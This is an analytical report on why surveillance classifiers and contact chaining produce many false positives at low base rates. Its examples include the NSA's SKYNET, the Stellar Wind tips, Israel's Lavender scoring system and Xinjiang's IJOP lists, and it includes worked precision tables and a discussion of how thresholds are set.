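The clearest real example is a US National Security Agency (NSA) search for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. NSA analysts described the search in 20 slides in June 2012, which Edward Snowden later leaked and The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). They scored about 55 million "selectors" (mobile phone identifiers) that the agency had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

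The analysts had seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers that they attributed to known couriers. They summarised each phone's behaviour in 80 features, including how many cell towers it had used, since couriers travelled more than most people. To test a method, they trained it on six of the pairs and checked how high the seventh scored compared with randomly chosen phones, whose users they assumed were all innocent.

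Their first method measured how close each phone was to the average courier. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag 20% of the random phones, which would mean 11 million people's phones out of the whole 55 million. They then switched to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. This cut the false alarm rate to 0.18%, while still missing half of the couriers. Finally, they cut the rate to 0.008% by adding training examples. They found these by searching the agency's own reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

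The two lower rates therefore belong to two versions of the classifier. Press coverage didn't always distinguish between them. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) treats them as better and worse test results for one system, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives only the higher one. Across 55 million phones, a rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008% means about 4,400. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew.

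| Couriers among the 55 million | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

A thousand is probably a generous guess for the number of couriers who served the senior leadership. It would make the base rate one in 55,000, so even the better version's false positive rate would be more than four times the base rate. A flag from that version has a very high likelihood ratio of 6,250, yet nine out of ten flagged people would still be innocent. The version would be much better than random selection for choosing phones for an analyst to look at, but hopeless for identifying couriers.

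### What the SKYNET slides show

The analysts behind SKYNET, which often comes up in discussions of guilt by association, wrote that they were working "without using any call chaining techniques from known selectors", meaning that they did not follow calls outwards from a suspect's phone. The classifier relied on resemblance instead, though information about contacts may have played a part. The Intercept (2015) reported that the analysts wanted to measure each phone user's "social network" as well as travel, and that a related presentation included the question of whom travellers called when they arrived.

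The strongest evidence in the program's favour is that the 500 highest-scoring phones included 21 that the agency had already "tasked", or put under surveillance. Chance alone would have produced 0.64, according to the results table in the copy held by the ACLU, a US civil liberties group. The top 100 included 6, against 0.13 by chance. The scores clearly picked up something that interested the agency, though not necessarily courier work. If the chance figures are for all 55 million phones, the agency had about 70,000 of them under surveillance. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

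The count of tasked phones may also be circular. Before the analysts added phone numbers from the agency's reports to the training data, the top 500 had only 5 tasked phones. The numbers in those reports may well have been under surveillance already, and a random forest gives high scores to its own training examples. The slides give no indication that the analysts removed these phones from the ranking before counting. The analysts took the 21 phones as a sign that they were "on the right track", and their closing slide called the high number "hopefully indicative" of good performance.

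Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job required him to travel and meet militants. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and gives his number in a US terrorism database, so The Intercept concluded that the government had suspected him before SKYNET scored him. He "absolutely" denied being a member, and the agency declined to explain the label. The analysts used his score to show what the program could do. If he was only a journalist, his score was a false positive that looked like a success because he was already on a list.

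Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as saying that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the results were worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records used to train it. He later told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

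Ball was right about the number of couriers. With seven examples, a 50% miss rate means the classifier found three or four, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 10% to 90%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms, 0.008% of the 100,000 phones in the test set. The extra training data made the classifier slightly worse on one other measure in the results table, which rewards ranking the missing courier very near the top.

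His point about reusing records is only partly right. The analysts left out each pair before testing on it, though if one courier owned two of the seven, the courier's other phone would have stayed in the training data. It is less clear whether they measured false alarms on the same 100,000 random phones they used to train the forest. If they did, the forest had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent, and the real false alarm rate could be much higher than either figure.

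### Whether the scores led to strikes

Ball's comments came from an Ars Technica article headlined *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. The article's summary cites a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". The arithmetic can't support the headline by itself, because a false alarm becomes a death only if somebody acts on it, and the slides don't show that a score led directly to a strike.

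Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins made this objection in *The Guardian*. The article describes it as unlikely that such a program chose targets alone, and more likely that analysts and commanders used its output as one of several sources. How much weight they gave it would still be an open question. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but until 2023 the US Defense Department denied in its manual that any such legal presumption existed. An analyst who read "0.008% false alarms" as near certainty would see no doubt, and therefore no reason to apply the presumption.

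### False alerts when there are thousands of things to match

Pollanen's paper deals with systems that collect many facts about each person and flag anyone who matches enough of them. Suppose a system checks 1,000 attributes, such as visits to particular places, and an innocent person has an independent 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15, and there are about 7 × 10³² possible sets of 15. An innocent person matches five attributes on average. In a city of a million innocent people, about 226 will match at least 15. If the city also has ten targets and the system flags all of them, its precision is about 4%.

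Small differences in how closely people are watched can cause large differences in false alerts. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. Residents of the more heavily watched neighbourhood are four times as likely to match any one attribute. The system falsely flags 32,300 of them, about 23 times as many as the 1,400 it flags in the other neighbourhood.

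These counts come from a model in which a person's matches are independent of each other. But someone who visits one flagged street will probably visit the next one too, so matches cluster and more people reach high totals. Pollanen gives a rough method for estimating this effect but not a proof. He also tried 15 made-up warning signs on census records for 30,162 people. For thresholds of four to seven signs, the system flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the independent model predicted. At eight, it flagged slightly fewer than predicted.

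The claim in the paper's abstract that no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale is too strong. The paper's theorem about how long a system lasts keeps the threshold fixed while the data grow exponentially, which makes false alerts overwhelming. In the border security example, a traveller starts with one chance match on average and needs five to be flagged. After four years of 50% annual growth, the average is five, and more than half of innocent travellers would be flagged. But an operator could raise the threshold. With 2,000 attributes and a threshold of 30 in the first example, the same model gives about one false alert per four million people instead of 226 per million. Whether that would work in practice depends on the new attributes being independent of the old ones, and on real targets matching enough of them.

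Two of the main theorems, on the population size at which false alerts become near certain and on the lifetime of a system, also assume that different people's matches are independent. The formula for precision doesn't need this assumption, because expected numbers of false and true alerts add up the same way whether or not people's alerts are related. If each person's false alert rate is fixed, positive dependence between people makes at least one false alert less likely, not more likely as Pollanen writes. For example, if two people each have a 1% chance of a false alert, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 1.99% if their alerts are independent, but 1% if they always occur together. Dependence groups the mistakes together without changing their average number, so an agency might have several months with few false alerts and then flag many people at once, such as everyone who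 went to the same wedding.

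## Whether following links from known suspects overcomes low base rates

Schneier's argument and most of the arithmetic so far assume that each person is scored alone. But people who plan a large attack usually plan it together, so a system that uses the connections between people has more evidence about each of them than a single score provides. In 2003, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau used this idea in *Information Awareness* to make the strongest technical reply to the false-alarm argument. They wrote during the row over Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program on searching huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. DARPA, which ran the program, helped pay for their work, though they said they were not defending any particular system.

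### What the critics had assumed

Jensen and colleagues thought the critics were attacking a naive design. That design treats people as statistically independent, so facts about a person's associates can't help classify that person. It also gives each person a yes or a no instead of a score, and it goes through the data only once, so it can't correct mistakes later.

They also found a fault in one of the critics' figures. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had told Congress that monthly screening with an error rate of 0.1% could wrongly identify 3 million Americans a year. The total would be that high only if each month's false alarms fell mostly on new people. A classifier is more likely to misidentify the same people every month, so the true total could be as little as a tenth of that.

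Replacing the yes-or-no classifier with a ranking matters least. A ranking lets an agency choose how many people to examine, but each threshold has its own false positive rate, so the formula for precision still applies. Any real gain has to come from the links and the repeated passes, because these can add new evidence.

### A simulation with cells of five

Their simulated population had 1,000 clusters of five people, which could stand for families, social groups or terrorist cells. Each cluster had a 2% chance of consisting entirely of targets and otherwise contained none, so a typical run had about 100 targets among 5,000 people. Each person's score was drawn from a bell curve centred 1.5 standard deviations higher for targets than for everybody else, which leaves a lot of overlap. Each person had four links to other people, and each link had a 50% chance of staying inside the cluster.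 The classifier could use the links but not the cluster memberships.

In the second pass, the classifier replaced each person's score with the average of that score and their neighbours' scores. (Macskassy and Provost's algorithm also averages, but it spreads labels from known targets over many rounds.) An innocent person with an unusually high score usually has neighbours with ordinary scores, and a target with a low score usually has accomplices with higher ones, so averaging tends to correct both errors. The second-pass ROC curve was better than the first-pass curve at every threshold, and the gain grew as more of the links stayed inside the cluster.

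Jensen and colleagues also tried collecting the data in stages. They started with the 2% of people with the highest individual scores, then gathered those people's links and their contacts' links. Results were somewhat worse, but the system needed complete records for only about 10% of the population, though that would be 30 million people in a country of 300 million. Staging can work because one high-scoring member can lead to the rest of a cell. At a low base rate, about 29% of targets would score in the top 2%, so a cell of five would have about an 82% chance of including at least one such person if members' scores are independent.

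The paper reports its results as ROC curves and AUCs, which don't depend on the base rate, and gives no precision figures. Its base rate was 2%, which is 200 times the one in 10,000 that it treats as an upper limit for terrorists in the United States.

### The gain at one target in 10,000

In a hypothetical population of one million, 100 people are targets in 20 cells of five, and the other 999,900 belong to innocent groups of five. As in the simulation, targets score 1.5 standard deviations higher than innocent people on average. The threshold is the targets' average score, so it catches half of them.

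With one score per person, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the innocent average. About 6.68% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the system flags about 66,800 innocent people along with 50 targets. Its precision is 50 ÷ 66,850, or about 0.075%.

Now suppose the system gives each person the average of all five scores in the group. The average for a cell of targets is still centred on 1.5, but chance errors partly cancel out. If the five errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls from 1 to 1 ÷ √5, or 0.447. The threshold is then 1.5 ÷ 0.447 = 3.35 standard deviations above the innocent average, and 0.04% of innocent people exceed it. The system still flags 50 targets on average, but it flags only about 398 innocent people, so precision rises to 50 ÷ 448, or 11%.

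Averaging alone produces this improvement of about 150 times. Everyone in a group now has the same average, so the classifier flags whole groups, typically 10 of the 20 cells and about 80 innocent families.

But the example is more favorable than the simulation because it leaves out contacts outside the group. If each person had four outgoing links and half of those left the cluster, a target's average would cover about 7.6 people: the target, 2.6 accomplices and four outsiders with ordinary scores. Including the outsiders lowers the target's expected average from 1.5 to just over 0.7. If one person in 10,000 were a target, catching half the targets would give a precision of only about 0.2%, even with independent errors. At the simulation's base rate of 2%, the same averaging would raise precision from 13% to about 25%.

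### Errors shared by a family or a community

Errors in the scores of linked people are also rarely independent. A family with relatives in a war zone may phone the same region, send money there and visit together. If these habits raise the score, it will be wrong about the parents and the children for the same reason, and their high scores will seem to confirm one another. The same can happen to a community whose members use the same money-transfer shop.

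The effect depends on the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For *n* scores with correlation *ρ* between each pair, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

With five scores and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.775. The threshold is now only 1.94 standard deviations above the average for innocent people, and 2.6% of them exceed it.

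| Score used | Standard deviation | Innocent people flagged per million | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's score | 1 | 66,800 | 0.07% | 0.86 |
| Average of five, independent errors | 0.447 | 398 | 11% | 0.99 |
| Average of five, correlation 0.1 | 0.529 | 2,290 | 2.1% | 0.98 |
| Average of five, correlation 0.5 | 0.775 | 26,400 | 0.2% | 0.91 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts precision by four fifths while hardly changing the AUC. Adding contacts would not solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.5 the variance of their average score cannot fall below 0.5. Averaging the scores of a thousand accomplices would still give a precision of only about 0.3%.

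Jensen and colleagues acknowledged all this in general terms. They called the assumption of independent errors "almost certainly false" in many cases and warned that it could produce clusters of innocent people who all look guilty. They proposed basing the first score on facts known to be independent of who is linked to whom. Few such facts come to mind, because people tend to live, shop and travel with those they are close to.

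They also admitted that the method does almost nothing to find people who act alone. It could even make them harder to find, because averaging cuts the expected score of a lone attacker with seven innocent contacts from 1.5 to about 0.19. Targets who know that a system relies on links can also change whom they contact and how, which is easier than changing most of what a medical test measures.

### Jonas and Harper's distinction

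Averaging scores across a population still requires scoring everyone in it. Investigators can instead start with someone they already have reason to suspect. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used this distinction to separate useful analysis from useless analysis. What they call "subject-based" analysis traces links from known people or things to others, while "pattern-based" analysis searches a large data set for people who fit a statistical pattern, without starting from a particular suspect.

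They rejected pattern-based searches for terrorists partly because of false positives and partly because, as Schneier had also argued, terrorism lacks the recognisable patterns of card fraud. Major attacks came once or twice every few years and were planned and carried out differently. Searching for unusual behaviour instead would mostly flag innocent people, and terrorists could avoid detection by acting normally.

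One of their examples is a list that Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, made just after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion, and got 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. If only the 19 hijackers count as targets in a population of 300 million, being on the list multiplied the odds of being a hijacker by about 66,000. That is far better than any detector in this report so far, but precision was still only 0.4%. Asher also already knew what had happened, so the method would probably have done worse before the attacks.

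The case for subject-based analysis also comes from September 11. By late August 2001 the FBI was looking for two men with known links to al-Qaeda, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had used their real names on California driving licences. Al-Hazmi had been in the San Diego phone book. He booked his ticket with the same Visa card and address as another hijacker, Salem al-Hazmi. Abdulaziz al-Omari used the frequent flyer number of Mohamed Atta, another hijacker. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never had a counterterrorism lead before, and allowed him 30 days to open a case. Jonas and Harper argue that ordinary detective work could have exposed enough of this network to disrupt the plot, though they concede it would be "Monday morning quarterbacking" to suggest it could have caught all 19 men.

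The list of connections contains only links between hijackers and leaves out any innocent people who had shared an address, hotel or mailbox with them. The case for following links is good here, but hindsight makes following them look easier than it would have been in August 2001.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the distinction was largely false. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), he gives the example of frequent flyer accounts. Sharing an account may mean nothing, but sharing one with a suspected terrorist deserves a look. He argues that an agency may have to screen for shared accounts in general to find the ones shared with suspects. In this example it usually wouldn't have to, because an agency that already knows the suspect can look up his account and see who else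 uses it.

Taipale's better argument was that real systems work in stages. They start with a group in which targets are more common than usual, apply a screen that takes few resources, and then apply a more accurate one that takes more to whoever remains. Links from the targets found at each stage can recover others that the earlier screens missed. Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, replied that researchers can't assume they know which population contains the terrorists, and that a flag is not a confirmed target. If suspects could stay on the list just because they were linked to other suspects, then by "the Kevin Bacon principle" nearly everyone would be on it. He wrote that links might make pattern-based searches work, but that more likely "link analysis is what actually works".

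Each of Taipale's stages would help only if it added independent evidence, as with a second test for a rare disease. Harper's Kevin Bacon objection also applies to the method he prefers, because a search that starts from a real suspect will reach a large part of the population if it follows enough links.

### One, two and three hops

Analysts call this contact chaining. They start with a phone number, the seed, and retrieve the numbers in direct contact with it, which are one hop away. The contacts of those numbers are two hops away, and so on. Suppose each person has 100 contacts whom the search has not already reached. The seed's owner belongs to a cell of five and has called the other four members. Everyone else has the usual 1 in 10,000 chance of being a target.

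| Search goes out to | People reached | Targets among them | Share who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Two hops | 10,100 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Three hops | 1,010,100 | 105 | 0.01% |

The first hop raises the share of targets to 400 times the base rate. By the third hop, a person on the list is hardly more likely to be a target than somebody picked at random, and the search finds 105 targets only because it has reached a million people. Real searches would reach fewer people where friends have the same contacts, but more where a chain passes through a busy shop or a help line. The table also understates how well longer chains find targets if the members of a cell avoid calling each other directly.

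The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the privacy watchdog for US counterterrorism programs, published an argument for following links two hops from a suspect. In its example, investigators know that A and C are both connected to a terrorist network, but they don't have C's call records. A has been calling B, whom they don't recognize. Only B's records would show that B also talks to C and may be a go-between. According to PCLOB, a second hop can also reveal a person at the centre of a network and save the time needed to get separate court orders.

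These are real advantages, but B stands out because of contact with two known suspects, not proximity to one. An agency could get most of the benefit by keeping only the people whose links lead to a second suspect and discarding the thousands of others.

### The Section 215 phone records program

After September 11 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, later under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Analysts could search the records only by starting from an approved phone number, called a seed. According to the oversight board's 2014 report, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2014), one of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" linking the number to terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve calling records out to the third hop, which covered the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

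The searches were subject-based in Jonas and Harper's sense, but the government also collected records on people under no suspicion. Starting from a suspect limits only whose records an analyst looks at.

The board found "no instance" in which the program had directly contributed to the discovery of a previously unknown terrorist plot, and recommended that the government end it. Freegovinfo.info quotes both conclusions and lists dissenting statements by two board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. The finding is strong evidence against the program's value but weaker evidence against link-following in general, because plots are so rare that even a good method might find none in several years, and investigators could often have got a suspect's call records in other ways.

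### How many Stellar Wind tips were useful

A better test would be to count what happened to individual tips, which the FBI tried to do for Stellar Wind, the secret surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorised in October 2001. The NSA gave the FBI American phone numbers and email addresses that had been in contact with people it suspected of terrorism abroad. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how, in January 2006, about 30 FBI analysts spent a week tracing the results of a random sample of tips from 2001 to 2005. They judged 1.2% of the sampled tips significant, meaning that they led to the identification of a terrorist, the deportation of a suspected terrorist, or the recruitment of an informant who could report on terrorists.

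If one person in 10,000 was a target and every significant tip had found one, a tip would have multiplied the odds by about 120, close to the ratio of 100 for calling a known target in the earlier invented example. Link-following would then have been working roughly as hoped, but it would still have sent agents to the wrong person about 99 times out of 100.

The figure could be too low or too high. The study counted tips as not significant if FBI headquarters had never sent them to a field office (28% of the sample) or if the field offices had reported no result (another 22%). Leaving these out would double the share to 2.4%. The definition also excluded tips that only led to the opening of an investigation. But some of the significant tips concerned people the FBI was already investigating, so they were not new discoveries. A second study, of email tips from August 2004 to January 2006,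 found none that were significant, though many of the investigations were still open.

Interviews in Seattle showed one way a sound lead could point to an innocent person. Some of the foreign phones belonged to shops that sold prepaid calls to people with no phone at home. A terrorist may well have used such a phone, but so had relatives of people in Seattle. The NSA's records showed which phones had been connected but not who was calling, so the FBI could not use them alone to link two people.

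According to emptywheel's *Stellar Wind IG Report Working Thread* (2015), a blogger's notes on a related report, the NSA decided that only the first two hops were useful. This is unsurprising, because the number of people reached grows quickly with each hop.

FBI officials disagreed about whether the tips were worth having. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, none of the field agents it interviewed could name an investigation in their office in which a tip had played a significant role, although they generally thought the information might be useful later. The head of the FBI unit that handled the tips said the feedback from field offices amounted to little more than "You're sending us garbage". Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, said the FBI had treated the leads as certain when they were only "narrow threads". FBI director Robert Mueller said he would not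 dismiss a program because of its percentage of hits.

Mueller has a point, since a 1% chance of finding a terrorist can justify a phone call or a database search. But his policy after September 11 was that "no lead goes unaddressed", and one supervisor complained that he couldn't prioritize the tips, very few of which he thought would have been priorities on their merits. While checking tips, agents sometimes turned up personal details about the people who lived with a phone's owner, and field offices generally put what they had learned about the owner into FBI databases even when they found no connection to terrorism.

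## How thresholds are set by costs, by capacity and by quota

Robert Mueller's rule that "no lead goes unaddressed" in effect set the FBI's threshold at zero, since any tip was enough to send an agent out. Most organisations have to limit how many people they flag. Some stop when flagging one more person would do more harm than good, some when their staff run out of time, and some only when they reach a number somebody has demanded. A classifier that is fairly precise under one of these rules can be too imprecise to be useful under another.

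### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a particular person is a target. Flagging that person does harm if they are innocent, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − *p*) × C(false positive). Leaving them alone does harm if they are a target, so the expected cost of that is *p* × C(false negative). Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which works out as

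*p* > C(false positive) ÷ (C(false positive) + C(false negative))

If missing a target and flagging an innocent person are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to 1%, and if a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, it rises to 90%. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens to the people flagged, and it should be far higher if they are detained than if they get a phone call.

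The formula is easy to misuse. The cost of a false negative should include only the harm that the action would have prevented, so if a search stops one attack in five, only a fifth of the damage counts. *p* has to be a real probability, and a score of 80 out of 100 usually isn't one, particularly if developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of targets and non-targets.

People will also disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and no agency has a set figure for the harm of a wrongful detention. But the formula can be used to infer an agency's implied weighting from whom it detains. An agency that detains people who have a 1% chance of being targets is acting as if a missed target were at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful detention, whether or not anyone there has made that comparison.

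### Ceilings and floors

Under a capacity rule, the organisation ranks everyone by score and takes as many from the top as its staff can check. This is sensible when a check is quick and does little harm. Nobody has to agree on how to weigh missed targets against needless checks, and if the score ranks people well, no other group of the same size would be expected to contain more targets. The weakness is that the organisation sets the cutoff without considering whether the last person selected is worth checking.

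Under a quota, the organisation lowers the threshold until it has the required number. The arithmetic is the same, since both rules fix how many people get a flag. The difference is that capacity is a ceiling and a quota is a floor. A team that can check 100 people may stop at 60 if the remaining scores look weak, while a team that must produce 100 has to keep going. (The fixed cut-offs that some child welfare agencies apply to their risk scores can come from any of these three methods.)

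### One classifier at three thresholds

The table uses an invented population of a million people, 1,000 of whom are targets. Innocent people's scores follow a bell curve, and targets' scores follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. This is a very good classifier, with an AUC of 0.98. Thresholds are given in standard deviations above the average innocent score.

| Threshold | People flagged | Targets among them | Precision | Chance that a person exactly at the threshold is a target |
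|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 190 | 159 | 83% | 64% |
| 3 | 1,850 | 500 | 27% | 8% |
| 2 | 23,600 | 841 | 3.6% | 0.45% |

The classifier is the same in every row. If the agency wants 190 names, most will be correctly flagged, but if it wants 23,600, nearly all will be flagged by mistake.

The last column matters more than precision for deciding whether to lower the threshold, because precision is an average over everyone on the list, including the high-scoring cases that raise it. Expanding the list from 1,850 names to 23,600 adds about 21,700 people, of whom 341, or 1.6%, are targets. Among the lowest-scoring people added, only 0.45% are targets, so applying the whole list's precision of 3.6% to them would overstate their chance of being targets by a factor of eight. By the cost formula, flagging them makes sense only if a missed target is more than 220 times as bad as a false flag. At the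 threshold of 3, the required ratio is about 11.

An agency with a fixed number of names to produce must also flag that many people however few targets there are. If the population had only 100 targets instead of 1,000, precision on the same 1,850 names would drop from 27% to 2.9%. If the agency instead used the cost formula and kept the 8% cut-off, it would flag about 100 people, and 21% of them would be targets.

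Repeated quotas are worse than a single one because the best candidates are used up first. Suppose the agency needs 1,850 new names every week and gets no new information about anyone. The share of names that are targets falls from 27% in the first week to 5.6% in the second and 3.1% in the third. Fresh evidence would slow this decline, but an agency that keeps its quota after using up its strong cases should expect a similar pattern.

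### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives the most direct account of a threshold moving with demand. For this investigation, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people as potential targets for air strikes. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said the numbers changed constantly because they depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

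B. also said that his superiors kept demanding more targets, so "in a day without targets", meaning a day when nobody's score was high enough to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the definition of an operative was broad, he said, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said he had decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen.

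This is first-hand testimony that demand changed the threshold, though the witness is anonymous and describes pressure, not a written quota. Evidence of pressure also comes from a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, described in an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel (2026) cites in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. According to that account, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army said it had struck 15,000. Those totals include buildings, which the army found partly with a separate tool called the Gospel, so we can't tell from them what happened to anyone's Lavender score.

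#### What went into the score

Lavender seems to have worked mainly by resemblance. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool that Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program starts with a few known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown, and looks among them for people who resemble the known members.

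Some of the features were probably based on associations. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 on building a "target machine" gives the example of being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, along with individual habits such as changing phones every few months. +972's sources said the program sometimes marked militants' relatives by mistake because their communication patterns were similar. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak include family relations among the data available to the army. Nobody outside the army knows how much weight the program gave any of these features.

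The training labels may have been a bigger problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the people labelled "Hamas operatives" in the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A program trained on such people will give high scores to others with similar patterns of phone use and travel, many of whom are civilians.

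#### The 10% error

+972 Magazine reported that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. The 90% is a precision figure, so if it applied to all 37,000 people Lavender selected, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

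The figure is remarkably high. The army puts the number of Hamas militants in the tens of thousands. If the two groups' armed wings had 40,000 members (a guess), Lavender would have had to find 83% of them while wrongly marking only 0.16% of everybody else. With bell-shaped scores, that requires a gap of about 3.9 standard deviations, well beyond the three in the invented example. This is possible, because the base rate would be high, at nearly 2%, and few populations have lived under closer surveillance. But a sample check can mislead when the people doing it rely on the same intelligence as the program.

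The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. If they later lowered the threshold, the people added would have been less likely to be militants than those already on the list. Suppose the first 30,000 names were 90% right and the next 7,000 only 40% right. The full list would then contain 7,200 people who were not militants, almost twice the 3,700 implied by a 10% error rate.

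Human review could have removed some of these mistakes, but B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check can't catch a civilian man with a high score, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

The sources also disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mostly to save bombs, while another said the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks into the war.

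#### The army's account

The Israeli army rejects nearly all of this. Its statement (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" for organising intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. According to the army, a person's inclusion can't be the only basis for treating them as a target. An analyst, it says, must examine the intelligence independently and an authorised officer must approve the result before an operational commander decides whether to strike.

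A database need not have a threshold, so if this description is complete, there was none to lower. That is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The Jerusalem Post, citing three people, describes Lavender as an algorithm that scores each person's likelihood of membership. According to +972, the Unit 8200 officer said of his tool in the lecture that Human Rights Watch studied, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also said that people made the final decisions. The army's rules and the officers' stories could both be accurate if the rules required a proper review and tired staff under pressure didn't carry one out.

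The argument started again in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor based on soldiers' testimony. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports the army's denial that it let AI select targets. A military official quoted in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) said that targeting has seven stages and that the film's interviewees had all served in the first, with no access to the later ones. This is a fair objection to claims about how the army approved strikes, but a weaker one to claims about scores, since people would presumably have used them in the first stage.

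RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems. Casualty figures such as those in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* don't measure Lavender's precision, because a strike on a correctly identified militant at home can kill ten relatives who were never targets.

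### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data on residents and send names to local officials. The fullest official figures are in a confidential notice that journalists published in 2019 as part of a leak called the China Cables. Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers one week in June 2017, when the platform sent 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" to four prefectures in southern Xinjiang. (The figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, so there is a mistake somewhere in the document or its translation.)

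| What happened to them | People | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The table has no row for people whom officials investigated and cleared, so any such people must be among the last 419. Officials sent 22 people to the camps for each person held on criminal grounds, so even by their own classification, very few people on the list were criminal suspects.

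The bulletin shows many errors in the data. Some people on the list had moved away or died, and some had identity documents or phones that other people were using. These would normally be reasons to doubt the flag, but the bulletin calls people who are hard to check "risks within risks" and orders officials to pursue them. If failing to confirm a suspicion counts as more suspicion, someone flagged by mistake has almost no way off the list.

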